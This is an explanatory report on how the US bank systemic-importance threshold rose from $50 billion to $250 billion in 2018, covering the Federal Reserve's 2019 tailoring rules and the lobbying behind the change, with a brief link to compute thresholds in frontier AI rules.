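# The 2018 rise in the US bank systemic-importance threshold and its lessons for frontier AI thresholds

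## What is a regulatory threshold, and why did Dodd-Frank set one at $50 billion?

A regulatory threshold is a number in a law or rule, such as an amount of assets, revenue or computing power, at or above which legal duties apply. The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010 (Dodd-Frank), the main law that the US Congress passed after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, set one at $50 billion in assets. Section 165 of the act required every bank holding company (a company that controls a bank and is supervised by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank) of that size or larger to meet stricter rules, called enhanced prudential standards. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Three banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion failed in 2023, which started a dispute over how much the higher threshold had contributed. Legislators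 now use thresholds in rules for advanced AI too, so the bank case bears on whether lobbying could raise those thresholds.

### A number in place of a risk

Legislators want to limit the damage that one bank's failure can do to everyone else, but a balance sheet doesn't show how large that damage would be. It does show total assets, which banks already report, so a bank and its supervisor can both tell whether the bank is above a threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (December 2017) makes the practical case that a dollar threshold is a simple, transparent and inexpensive proxy for systemic risk if size tracks that risk closely enough.

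The alternative to a threshold is to judge firms one at a time, which Dodd-Frank also does for nonbank financial firms. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, may designate an insurer or other nonbank for Federal Reserve supervision. It designated AIG, MetLife, Prudential Financial and GE Capital. By the end of 2017, a court had overturned MetLife's designation, the Council had withdrawn those of AIG and GE Capital, and only Prudential's remained. A bank has far less to dispute in court when the statute sets the threshold.

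The saving makes regulation less accurate, because a threshold can cover firms that threaten nobody if it is too low and miss a dangerous firm if it is too high. Firms also respond to the threshold itself. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reported some evidence that banks avoided a separate $10 billion threshold, where annual stress tests, caps on card fees and consumer-protection examinations began. Senator Richard Shelby, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained at a 2015 hearing that a bank already above $50 billion had no clear way out of the stricter rules and so had little incentive to reduce the risk it posed.

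A fixed dollar threshold also covers more and more banks as prices and output grow. A law can avoid this by indexing the threshold, which means adjusting it automatically in line with a published series such as nominal GDP, but Congress did not index the $50 billion threshold.

### Systemic importance

The $50 billion threshold was meant to address systemic risk, the chance that trouble at one institution spreads to others. A bank is systemically important if its failure could set off such a cascade. EconoFact's *Is Financial Regulation Doing the Right Amount to Prevent Cascading Crises?* (2018) gives the example of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. Nobody knew which other firms would suffer because Lehman couldn't meet its commitments, and that uncertainty itself put the whole system under stress.

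A bank's size matters for two reasons. A bank that owes more causes larger losses for its creditors when it defaults. And a large bank that runs short of cash has to sell many assets at once, which lowers their prices and hurts everyone else who holds them. Complexity and links to other firms also matter, and many economists think "too big to fail" really describes firms that are too complex or too interconnected to fail.

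Rescues also create what economists call moral hazard. If creditors expect the government to save a bank, they stop watching how much risk it takes, and the bank can borrow more cheaply than it should. Supporters of stricter rules for large banks saw those rules partly as a substitute for the discipline that creditors no longer supplied.

### What section 165 required

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017) contains the wording in force before the 2018 changes. Congress required the Federal Reserve to write standards for bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, and to make them stricter as a company's size and riskiness increased. Where possible, the Federal Reserve also had to ensure that small differences between companies did not cause "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the standards. This instruction is odd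 alongside a hard cutoff, and it shows that Congress expected the standards to tighten gradually above $50 billion.

The table gives the standards themselves, with their status when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in December 2017.

| Standard | What it does | Status, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Each year the company files a capital plan, and the Federal Reserve can block dividends if it rejects the plan. | In force |
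| Stress tests | The Federal Reserve projects the company's losses in a hypothetical downturn every year; the company runs its own tests twice a year. | In force |
| Liquidity | The company holds assets that it can quickly turn into cash and tests every month whether they would cover withdrawals under stress. | Mostly in force; one rule on stable funding only a proposal |
| Risk management | The company employs a chief risk officer. Publicly traded companies also need a risk committee on the board, from $10 billion upwards. | In force |
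| Resolution plan ("living will") | The company explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without government support or wider disruption. | In force |
| Credit exposure reports | The company reports how much it and other large financial firms stand to lose if the other side defaults. | Proposal only |
| Concentration limit | Exposure to any one outside company may not exceed 25% of the bank holding company's capital. | Proposal only |
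| Debt-to-equity limit of 15 to 1 | An emergency cap, which applies only if the Council finds that the company poses a grave threat to financial stability. | In force, never invoked |

The Federal Reserve could have added further standards, such as limits on short-term debt and a requirement to hold debt that converts into shares in a crisis. By the end of 2017 it had added none of these.

Some of the strictest rules were reserved for larger or more international banks. The full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold liquid assets worth at least 100% of the cash outflows expected in a 30-day stress, applied only to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Other banks above $50 billion faced a lighter version. Extra capital charges under Basel III, an international agreement on bank rules, applied only to a handful of the largest banks. A bank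 that crossed $50 billion therefore entered the lowest tier of the regime. Compliance could still be expensive for it, because a living will or a stress-testing department is largely a fixed expense, and a $60 billion bank spreads that over far less business than a $2 trillion one.

### Where the figure came from

A draft bill of July 2009 from the Treasury Department (2009) described its targets as "large, highly leveraged, and substantially interconnected financial companies". By the spring of 2010, the Senate's bill had a numerical threshold of $50 billion. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) explains that standards that tightened gradually from that size upwards would avoid identifying any bank holding company as systemically significant. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, later said, as quoted by the Congressional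 Research Service, that Congress had set the threshold well below the size at which anyone would call a bank too big to fail, and had thereby avoided creating a de facto list of banks that creditors could expect the government to rescue.

This explains why the threshold was low, but not why it was $50 billion rather than $40 billion or $75 billion. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2015, Shelby said that in five years no legislator or regulator had properly explained where the figure came from or what analysis supported it (*Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2016). Shelby wanted the law changed, but his criticism is consistent with the committee's 2010 explanation, which contains no calculation supporting the figure. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, later called the figure a "mistake", according to Morning Consult (2016).

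Much of the dispute was about what the $50 billion threshold meant. Shelby and the regional banks took it to mean that every bank above it was systemically important, which was plainly untrue of many of them. The statute gives this reading some support, since it calls for stricter standards than those for companies that "do not present similar risks" to financial stability. Senator Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the committee, answered at the same hearing that Congress had never meant the rules only for banks that were too big to fail. On that reading, a threshold that covers many non-systemic banks is working as Congress intended. Brown pointed to National City Bank in Cleveland, which did not survive 2008. Its end hurt the city and thousands of employees but did not bring down the financial system. The Congressional Research Service adds a fiscal reason for covering such banks, which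 is that the government lost money on its crisis investments in Ally Financial and CIT Group, midsized firms that few regarded as systemically important.

Either way, the threshold covered few banks. Better Markets' *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2015), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for tighter financial rules, counted 38 out of roughly 6,500. The Congressional Research Service also listed 38 institutions for June 2017, including the US holding companies of foreign banks. Twelve had more than $250 billion in assets, 21 had between $100 billion and $250 billion, and five had less. JPMorgan Chase, at $2,563 billion, was about fifty times the size of CIT Group, which was right at the threshold.

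The threshold depended on a firm's legal form as well as its size. Section 165 did not cover a bank without a holding company, however large it grew, and the Congressional Research Service found one such bank with more than $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve had also not applied the standards to six thrift holding companies above the threshold. Thrift holding companies own savings institutions, and these six were mostly insurance or investment firms. But Congress did prevent some holding companies from leaving the Federal Reserve's supervision by giving up their banks. Section 117, which bankers nicknamed the "Hotel California" provision, kept a company under supervision if it had at least $50 billion in assets at the start of 2010 and had taken crisis aid.

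### Total assets against a twelve-part score

Regulators already had a richer measure. To identify global systemically important banks, the international tier at the top of the system, they compute a score from 12 indicators in five groups:

- size, measured by total exposures;
- interconnectedness, or how much a bank owes to and is owed by other financial firms;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace its payments, custody and underwriting services;
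- complexity, which covers derivatives, trading assets and assets that are hard to value;
- activity across borders.

For each indicator the regulator takes the bank's share of the world total, then averages the shares with fixed weights and expresses the result in hundredths of a percent:

score = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's amount of indicator i, Xᵢ is the global total, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. A bank with 1% of the global total on every indicator would score 100. Regulators treat a bank that scores above 130 as globally systemically important.

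The Congressional Research Service listed these scores alongside total assets for large US institutions at the end of 2015. A few rows show how much the two measures can diverge.

| Institution | Assets ($ billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,352 | 464 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,788 | 250 |
| Goldman Sachs | 861 | 252 |
| U.S. Bancorp | 422 | 41 |
| Capital One | 334 | 20 |
| State Street | 245 | 148 |
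| Northern Trust | 117 | 56 |
| Zions | 60 | 3 |

State Street, which holds securities in custody for other investors, scored seven times as high as Capital One, a larger bank. Goldman Sachs matched Wells Fargo's score with half the assets. Robert DeYoung, a finance professor at the University of Kansas, told senators that size is neither a "necessary" nor a "sufficient" indicator of systemic risk, according to *Senate Banking on Systemic Importance of U.S. BHCs*, a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA. The table supports his claim in the middle of the range, but size tracks the scores much more closely at the extremes. The six largest banks had the six highest scores, and seven of the eight institutions below $100 billion scored 7 or less.

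Eight of the 34 banks scored above 130 and half scored below 15, which supports the critics of the $50 billion line. But the score measures a bank's global importance, while section 165 concerns the financial stability of the United States. A bank with a low total score can also have a large role in one market. So the analysts looked for banks with at least three times the group's median on any single indicator. Eighteen banks reached that level on several indicators. Four reached it on only one, and two of those four had under $100 billion in assets. The other 12 reached it on none, and the analysts thought they were unlikely to be systemically important.

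They found no natural place for a new threshold either, because below the few largest banks, assets decline in small steps from one bank to the next. A higher threshold also would not have separated traditional lenders from Wall Street firms, since some banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets relied less on loans and deposits than some much larger ones. Oliver Ireland, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2015 that he preferred a multi-factor measure, but he advised Congress against writing any particular formula into law because thinking on the subject was still changing. A multi-factor score measures risk more closely than a dollar figure does, but it depends much more on the judgment of the people who choose the indicators and weights.

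### The power that regulators left unused

Dodd-Frank allowed the $50 billion threshold to be raised without a new law. Under section 115 the Council could recommend a higher asset threshold, and under section 165 the Federal Reserve could then decide to adopt one. American Banker, a trade newspaper, called this a "little-noticed provision".

The power could be used only to raise the threshold above $50 billion, and only for subsections (c) to (g) of section 165. Those subsections deal with resolution plans, credit exposure reports and concentration limits, along with optional standards that the Federal Reserve had never imposed. Only Congress could change the threshold for capital, liquidity, supervisory stress tests and risk management, which included the rules that most affected a bank's daily funding.

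Regulators never used the power before Congress acted. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* shows that the threshold for all three mandatory standards the power covered was still $50 billion when the Senate passed its bill in March 2018. The Federal Reserve instead used a separate power to vary the standards among banks above the line, known as tailoring. In *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards to Bank Holding Companies*, Tarullo (2015) described to senators how the Federal Reserve already set its rules by size, scope and range of activities. Banks under $100 billion that mainly took deposits could file shorter living wills, for instance, and in 2017 the Federal Reserve dropped the qualitative part of its capital-plan review for simpler banks under $250 billion.

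### Thresholds for AI models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators often identify frontier models by their training compute, much as Congress identified important banks by their assets. A trigger is any condition that puts legal duties into effect. A threshold is the most common kind, but a trigger can also be an official finding, like the Council's finding of a "grave threat" that would activate the 15-to-1 debt limit.

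## What did the 2018 Act change?

Congress raised the threshold through section 401 of the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (the 2018 Act), which President Donald Trump signed on May 24, 2018, after a long campaign by regional banks. Most of the section replaces figures in Dodd-Frank with larger ones. It raised the size at which the Federal Reserve must apply enhanced prudential standards to a bank holding company under section 165 of Dodd-Frank from $50 billion to $250 billion.

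The 2018 Act raised the asset threshold at which the standards apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion. Congress also let the Federal Reserve apply any of the standards to companies with at least $100 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used that power to keep many of them for these companies, often in a weaker form.

### Release by size and date

The higher threshold took effect on the day of enactment for companies with less than $100 billion in assets. The Act also raised the asset threshold at which publicly traded companies had to have a risk committee on the board, from $10 billion under Dodd-Frank to $50 billion. Companies between $50 billion and $100 billion were subject to no other enhanced standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*.

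Companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets had to wait 18 months, until November 24, 2019, unless the Federal Reserve exempted them earlier. The Congressional Research Service counted 21 institutions in this group as of June 2017, compared with five in the group that the Act released outright. The Act left the treatment of most of the others to the Federal Reserve.

Congress kept the supervisory stress test for the $100 billion to $250 billion group but dropped Dodd-Frank's requirement to run it every year. The Federal Reserve must instead check "on a periodic basis" whether these companies have enough capital to absorb losses in bad economic conditions. Section 401 doesn't define "periodic", so the Federal Reserve could choose the interval.

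The Act loosened stress testing in other ways. It cut the number of scenarios from three to two by dropping the milder of the two downturns. It raised from $10 billion to $250 billion the threshold for tests that companies run themselves. Companies above the new threshold had been running two such tests a year, and these too became "periodic".

The Act kept global systemically important banks under the full set of standards whatever their size, by treating each as a company with at least $250 billion in assets. This was necessary for banks like State Street, whose assets at the end of 2015 were just under the new threshold but whose systemic-importance score was well above the cutoff.

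Several smaller amendments also favored the banks. The emergency debt limit of 15 to 1 now applies from $250 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve can choose whether to require credit exposure reports. Companies with less than $100 billion no longer pay the Federal Reserve's supervision fees, and the Federal Reserve must adjust the fees for those between $100 billion and $250 billion to match its changed responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected the new threshold to be one of the three provisions of the Act that would add most to the federal deficit.

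Congress did not index the new threshold either.

### The Federal Reserve's discretion between $100 billion and $250 billion

The power to reimpose standards is in a new subparagraph, section 165(a)(2)(C). It allows the Federal Reserve to apply any enhanced standard to one company or to several, either by an order or by a rule that it adopts after public notice and comment. The Federal Reserve must first determine that the standard is appropriate for one of two purposes:

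- to avert or reduce threats to US financial stability; or
- to support the "safety and soundness" of the companies that the standard would cover.

It must also consider the companies' capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size, along with any other risk factor that it thinks appropriate.

"Safety and soundness" is the supervisors' term for whether a bank is well run and likely to survive. The Federal Reserve can therefore apply a standard to a $150 billion bank because it would make that bank safer, without having to show that the bank could endanger the financial system. This is close to Senator Brown's view in 2015 that the rules were never only for banks that were too big to fail.

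The legal test is easy to meet, but the Act reversed the default. Before 2018, the standards applied automatically to a $150 billion company, and the Federal Reserve had to act to relax them. Under the Act, everything except the stress test and the risk committee lapses for a company of that size unless the Federal Reserve makes a determination and issues an order or rule, so most of the standards lapse if the regulator is too busy or reluctant to act.

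The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) records that commenters disagreed about how far the power reached. Some argued that the Act did not require any change for companies above $100 billion. Others thought Congress had meant to exempt companies below $250 billion from most of the standards. They argued that the Federal Reserve could not apply a standard to a company because of its size alone, and some of them wanted it to decide case by case. The Federal Reserve answered that it could act for a whole class of companies and that size was one of the statute's factors. The wording supports both points, since the subparagraph refers to a "bank holding company or bank holding companies" and lists size by name.

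### "May" becomes "shall"

The Act also required the Federal Reserve to differentiate among companies, individually or by category, based on their size, complexity and other risk factors. This tailoring had been optional until 2018, when section 401 of the Act replaced "may" with "shall" in section 165(a)(2)(A).

The Federal Reserve was already tailoring its rules, as Tarullo had told senators in 2015. The new word matters more as a legal constraint, because a bank could now argue that a uniform rule for all large companies breaks the statute. But Congress did not say how much the standards must differ, how many categories there should be or how much weight each factor deserves. Separate clauses preserve the Federal Reserve's existing authority to tailor and every federal banking agency's power to supervise banks for safety and soundness.

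### The four categories of 2019

The Federal Reserve finished its main rule under the Act in October 2019, and it took effect on December 31. The rule raised the general threshold for enhanced standards from $50 billion to $100 billion and sorted the companies above it into four categories. Category I is for the global systemically important banks. For the rest, the Federal Reserve looks at total assets and four other indicators of risk:

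- cross-jurisdictional activity, which is the sum of a company's claims and liabilities across borders;
- weighted short-term wholesale funding, or money due within a year that comes mainly from large, sophisticated lenders and may leave quickly in a crisis;
- nonbank assets, which the company holds in subsidiaries that are not banks;
- off-balance-sheet exposure, such as promised credit lines and derivatives.

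Each company goes into the strictest category for which it qualifies.

| Category | Companies | Federal Reserve stress test | Company-run stress test | Internal liquidity stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | US global systemically important banks | Every year | Every year | Monthly |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-jurisdictional activity | Every year | Every year | Monthly |
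| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in any of the other three indicators | Every year | Results published every two years | Monthly |
| IV | All others with $100 billion or more in assets | Every two years | None | Quarterly |

A company with less than $250 billion in assets can therefore be in Category II or III if one kind of risk is large enough. Companies in the top three categories also face a limit on their credit exposure to any single counterparty. An earlier rule, from 2018, had applied this limit only to global systemically important banks and companies with at least $250 billion, so it was a new burden for the others.

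The Federal Reserve had also considered using the systemic-importance score for every category. Most commenters preferred separate indicators because they were simpler and more transparent, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

Some commenters complained that the $75 billion threshold had little justification. The Federal Reserve replied that $75 billion equals 75% of the assets of a $100 billion company and 30% of the assets of a $250 billion company, so any company in that range that reaches the threshold has a substantial concentration of one risk. This shows that $75 billion is not a trivial amount, but not that $60 billion or $90 billion would be a worse threshold. For the $700 billion threshold, the Federal Reserve cited Wachovia, a bank with $780 billion in assets whose losses destabilized the financial system in 2008. Nobody asked the Federal Reserve to explain the $100 billion and $250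 billion thresholds, which Congress had set.

A company moves to a stricter category when its average over four quarters crosses a threshold. It moves to a more lenient one only after staying below the threshold in each of four consecutive quarters. Averaging stops a brief spike from changing a company's category. Some commenters still expected companies to shrink their exposures temporarily around reporting dates, and the Federal Reserve promised to watch for this.

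Other commenters wanted the Federal Reserve to index the thresholds to inflation, GDP or the size of the banking industry. It declined because the statute fixed the asset thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion, and the Fed thought indexing the others would add complexity and uncertainty. Instead, it planned to review them periodically and propose any changes for public comment.

### What fell away in Category IV

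Among companies that stayed under enhanced standards, those in Category IV got the largest reductions in requirements. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was in this category when the bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve stress-tested Category IV companies every two years instead of every year, and they no longer had to run their own stress tests. They still had to hold a buffer of liquid assets and test their liquidity, but the liquidity test became quarterly instead of monthly. They calculated their collateral positions monthly instead of weekly and had fewer requirements for monitoring liquidity within the day.

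The liquidity coverage ratio changed more. *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2019) applied the same four categories to this ratio and to capital. A Category IV company is subject to the ratio only if it has at least $50 billion in weighted short-term wholesale funding, and then at 70% of the full requirement. A third rule, from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, ended the section 165 living will requirement for US companies in Category IV.

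Capital rules changed less for most of the group. Companies still filed a capital plan every year and met the ordinary minimum ratios. Before 2019, any company with $10 billion in foreign exposure also had to calculate its capital requirements with internal models and meet a supplementary leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures, including those off the balance sheet. Companies in Category IV no longer had to do either. In 2021, the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Capital Planning and Stress Testing Requirements* adapted capital planning, reporting and the stress capital buffer to Category IV. The buffer is extra capital that depends on a company's losses in the stress test.

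The Federal Reserve justified the lighter liquidity rules on the grounds that these companies, as a group, relied less on short-term wholesale funding than larger banks. It judged them "less prone to funding disruptions, even under stress conditions". By its figures for the second quarter of 2019, banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, the Category IV size range, had an average complexity score of 3.5, against 104.7 for the global systemically important banks. But they were still clearly more complex on average than the banks Congress had released, those between $50 billion and $100 billion, which averaged only 0.4.

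The Federal Reserve also had evidence that supported stricter rules. Its staff estimated that stress at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would reduce quarterly growth in real GDP by about 107%, enough to turn growth slightly negative. The same stress spread over five banks with $20 billion each would reduce growth by about 22%. One commenter objected that the study used a flawed measure of bank stress and did not control adequately for other causes of a downturn, so the exact percentages deserve caution. The Federal Reserve nonetheless relied on the study to defend size as a measure of risk, so it was loosening rules for companies whose failure it expected to do serious economic damage.

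Some commenters warned that companies could take more risk in the years without a stress test, and one wanted the existing rules to stay in place for a full business cycle before regulators loosened them. Others thought Category IV companies should face no enhanced standards. Lael Brainard was the only Federal Reserve governor to object to the final rule. She saw "little benefit to the banks or the system" to justify the added risk to financial stability, according to Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations*.

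### What Congress required and what the Federal Reserve chose

Three hypothetical companies help separate the effects of the Act from those of the 2019 rules. Each is a publicly traded US bank holding company with little foreign business, little short-term wholesale funding and less than $75 billion in each of the other indicators. The "before" column reflects the enhanced standards that the Federal Reserve first adopted in February 2014. *Enhanced Prudential Standards* (Gladin, Simmons and colleagues, 2014) describes these standards as applying mostly from $50 billion upwards.

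| Company's assets | Before the Act | What section 165 still required after the Act | After the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Yearly capital plan; yearly Federal Reserve stress test; two company-run stress tests a year; monthly liquidity stress tests; lighter liquidity coverage ratio; risk committee; living will | Risk committee | Risk committee |
| $150 billion | Same as the $60 billion company | Risk committee; periodic Federal Reserve stress test | Category IV: yearly capital plan; Federal Reserve stress test every two years; quarterly liquidity stress tests; risk committee |
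| $300 billion | Same, but with the full liquidity coverage ratio and stricter capital rules | All the main standards, with company-run stress tests now "periodic" | Category III: yearly capital plan; yearly Federal Reserve stress test; company-run results every two years; monthly liquidity stress tests; liquidity coverage ratio at 85% of the full requirement; counterparty limit; risk committee; living will |

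Congress itself exempted a company with $60 billion in assets from the other standards, and the new subparagraph gave the Federal Reserve no power to reapply them.

Congress and the regulators share responsibility for the changes to the $150 billion company's duties. Congress removed most of the automatic duties, and the Federal Reserve then restored some of them. It could have restored them all, since the Act allowed it to apply "any prudential standard" under section 165. It could also have kept the stress test yearly, since the Act required only that the test be periodic. It applied company-run stress tests to companies of this size in Category III, so it evidently believed it could require them in Category IV. Regulators chose the two-year interval and the quarterly liquidity tests, and they decided to end the liquidity coverage ratio.

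But some of that relief required the Act. Dodd-Frank required every company above $50 billion to undergo one supervisory stress test and run two of its own each year, and the Federal Reserve could not waive these tests by tailoring. It had more freedom over the liquidity coverage ratio, which regulators had created by rule and already made lighter for banks below $250 billion.

The $300 billion company was above the new threshold and gained little from section 401. Its largest savings came from regulators, who cut its liquidity coverage ratio to 85% and let it stop using internal models to calculate its capital requirements. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to differentiate among large companies but had not required either change.

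## Who pushed for the higher threshold, and why did it pass?

By 2014, four years after Dodd-Frank became law, one of the officials who applied the $50 billion threshold was saying publicly that it was too low. Regional banks agreed and campaigned for relief over the next four years. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, well above what several critics outside the industry had proposed.

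### Early critics of the $50 billion threshold

In April 2014 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a report by Mark Olson and Richard Neiman that recommended a threshold of $250 billion. *Growing Momentum to Refocus Regulatory Attention* (Schardin 2014) explains that this matched the size at which banks already came under additional rules based on the Basel agreements. A bank above the threshold would have been presumed systemically important, but it could have appealed to the Financial Stability Oversight Council with evidence that it was not. The Council could also have designated a smaller bank as systemically important.

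Tarullo (2014) proposed a smaller increase, to "$100 billion, perhaps", in *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation*, a speech to a banking conference in Chicago that May. He thought living wills and the Federal Reserve's elaborate stress tests were unnecessary for banks between $50 billion and $100 billion. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would keep the supervisory stress tests and a basic set of section 165 standards. The strictest liquidity and leverage rules would start at $250 billion.

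Tarullo also gave a reason to keep rules for midsized banks. About 80 US banks other than the eight global giants had more than $10 billion in assets, and together they held more than a third of the country's commercial banking assets. If several of them got into trouble at once, whole regions or industries could lose access to credit, even without a financial crisis. The danger would be greater if the banks had made similar loans.

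Barney Frank made his concession in a radio interview in November 2016. ABA Banking Journal's *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016) reports that he suggested $125 billion as an alternative, regretted that Congress had not indexed the threshold to inflation, and hoped that regulators would ease the rules for regional banks. By then Frank had an interest in the matter, since he had joined the board of Signature Bank, a New York bank still below $50 billion.

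### What the banks asked for

The banks made their case at a series of hearings in 2015. In March, Deron Smithy, the treasurer of Regions Bank, which had $120 billion in assets, testified to the Senate Banking Committee for a coalition called the Regional Bank Group. The committee also printed submissions from Fifth Third Bank, the Regional Bank Coalition and the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America. In July, the chief executive of Zions, one of the smallest banks above the threshold, testified at a House hearing (House Financial Services Committee, *Examining the Designation and Regulation of Bank Holding Company SIFIs*, 2015). Critics called any bank above $50 billion a "SIFI", short for systemically important financial institution.

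In a written statement for the Senate committee's March hearing, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked for a threshold of $250 billion. SVB was still below $50 billion in assets but expected to reach it soon. Becker cited the "low risk profile of our activities and business model", according to The Lever, an investigative news outlet. He argued that without a change SVB would have to divert money from lending to compliance without meaningfully reducing risk. That May, SVB announced a joint letter backing a bill from Senator Shelby (*Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support of Shelby Systemic Risk*, 2015).

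SVB spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying before the 2018 Act passed, according to The Lever's count from disclosure records. Its filings from around 2015 listed "financial regulatory reform" and the Systemic Risk Designation Improvement Act of 2015, a forerunner of the 2018 Act. Federal lobbying reports do not break down spending by subject, so the amount spent on the threshold is unknown. SVB also built connections by appointing Mary Miller, a former Treasury official under President Obama, to its board two months after Becker's statement. In 2016 Becker held a fundraiser at his home for Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat on the banking committee who later voted for the 2018 Act. SVB's political action committee gave Warner's campaigns $10,000 over two election cycles.

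The industry did not agree on a new asset threshold. The American Bankers Association, the main trade group, wanted to get rid of fixed asset thresholds. Its president, Frank Keating, wrote to the Washington Post in May 2015 that Congress should let regulators tailor supervision to each bank's business model and risk (ABA Banking Journal, 2015). When Senator Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, raised the idea of a $250 billion threshold or an activity test at the March hearing, Smithy answered that Regions preferred to look at a bank's activities (SIFMA, *Senate Banking on the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2015).

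### The case for a higher threshold

Much of the banks' argument was about cost. Smithy said that stress tests required spending on technology and staff, that they took up managers' and directors' time, and that customers bore part of the cost. He supported the tests in principle but thought the Federal Reserve's process had become too demanding. Shelby added that Wall Street banks could gain a competitive advantage from rules that they could afford easily but regional banks could not.

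Fixed compliance costs weigh more on smaller banks, but advocates of a higher threshold offered little evidence of how much the $50 billion threshold added to those costs. *The SIFI Debate* (2017), from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, called compliance costs "enormous", particularly for regional and midsized banks. An American Banker opinion article, *Scrapping $50B threshold will let 30 big banks off the hook*, replied that bank profits were at or near record highs. Profits that high make it harder to believe that the rules were crippling the industry, though they don't prove that the rules were worth their cost.

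Legal uncertainty was another reason for Congress to act. Dodd-Frank allowed regulators to raise the threshold for some standards, but Oliver Ireland pointed out in a written answer to Shelby that the law required living wills under two subsections and allowed a higher threshold under only one. He thought a court might well uphold a higher threshold for living wills, but he wanted Congress to remove the doubt.

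Critics also objected to the cliff effect, the jump in a bank's obligations when it crosses a threshold. A bank with $49 billion in assets that makes $1 billion in new loans takes on all the costs of the stricter regime at once, though the loans barely increase its risk. This gives it a reason to stop growing, or to cross the threshold only through a merger large enough to spread the costs over much more business.

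New York Community Bancorp appeared to face this problem. Its chief executive, Joseph Ficalora, said he did not want to "tiptoe" across the $50 billion threshold, according to the finance magazine CFO, which noted in 2014 that the only certain way to avoid the rules was to shed assets. Milken Institute's *Designating Bank SIFIs* reports that the bank had $49 billion in assets in 2015, while Zions, the smallest bank above the threshold, had $58 billion. A bank could be just below the threshold for other reasons, but Ficalora's remark suggests that it influenced his plans. The New York Fed's evidence of banks staying below a threshold concerned the separate $10 billion threshold.

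Cliff effects are a weak argument for a $250 billion threshold in particular, because raising a threshold moves the abrupt jump in requirements to a larger bank size. Increasing requirements gradually would reduce the problem more directly. Dodd-Frank had called for gradual increases, and the bankers' association wanted requirements to be more gradual still.

### The case against $250 billion

Some experts defended the original threshold. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, told the Senate committee in 2015 that total assets understated some regional banks' exposure. He preferred to measure total exposure, which includes off-balance-sheet commitments. Ten bank holding companies had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets at the end of 2013. Four of them had more than $100 billion in total exposure, and two more had between $95 billion and $100 billion. Another two were subsidiaries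 of foreign banks that had recently failed the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Johnson's objections left only Huntington and Zions as plausible candidates for exemption.

Johnson also compared the size of banks with the size of the economy. Continental Illinois had about $40 billion in assets, or 1% of US GDP, when it failed in 1984. He concluded that regulators in 2015 should pay close attention to a bank as its total exposure approached $150 billion. That is a stronger argument against a $250 billion threshold than against a $100 billion one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more cautious at the hearing and preferred to cover some banks that posed little risk, "since the American taxpayers are on the hook".

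After the committee approved the $250 billion threshold in December 2017, the law professor Arthur Wilmarth, in *Raising SIFI threshold to $250B ignores lessons of past crises*, argued that $100 billion would be justified but $250 billion was much too high. He based this mainly on three firms that needed emergency deals in 2008:

| Firm | Assets | What happened | Federal support |
|---|---|---|---|
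| Countrywide | $200 billion | Bank of America bought it and suffered large mortgage losses | For Bank of America: $40 billion in capital, $120 billion in asset guarantees and $44 billion in debt guarantees |
| National City | $145 billion | PNC bought it to prevent its failure | For PNC: $7.7 billion in capital and $5 billion in tax benefits |
| GMAC | $210 billion | The Federal Reserve let it become a bank holding company | $17.2 billion in capital and $7.4 billion in debt guarantees |

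All three firms would have been below the new threshold. In early 2009, regulators also promised whatever capital was needed to keep the 19 largest banks from failing, all of which had more than $100 billion in assets. Wilmarth read this as an official admission that banks of that size were too big to fail. He argued that regional banks and the largest banks had held similar risky assets in every US banking crisis since 1980, so regulators felt compelled to rescue the regional banks to stop runs on the others.

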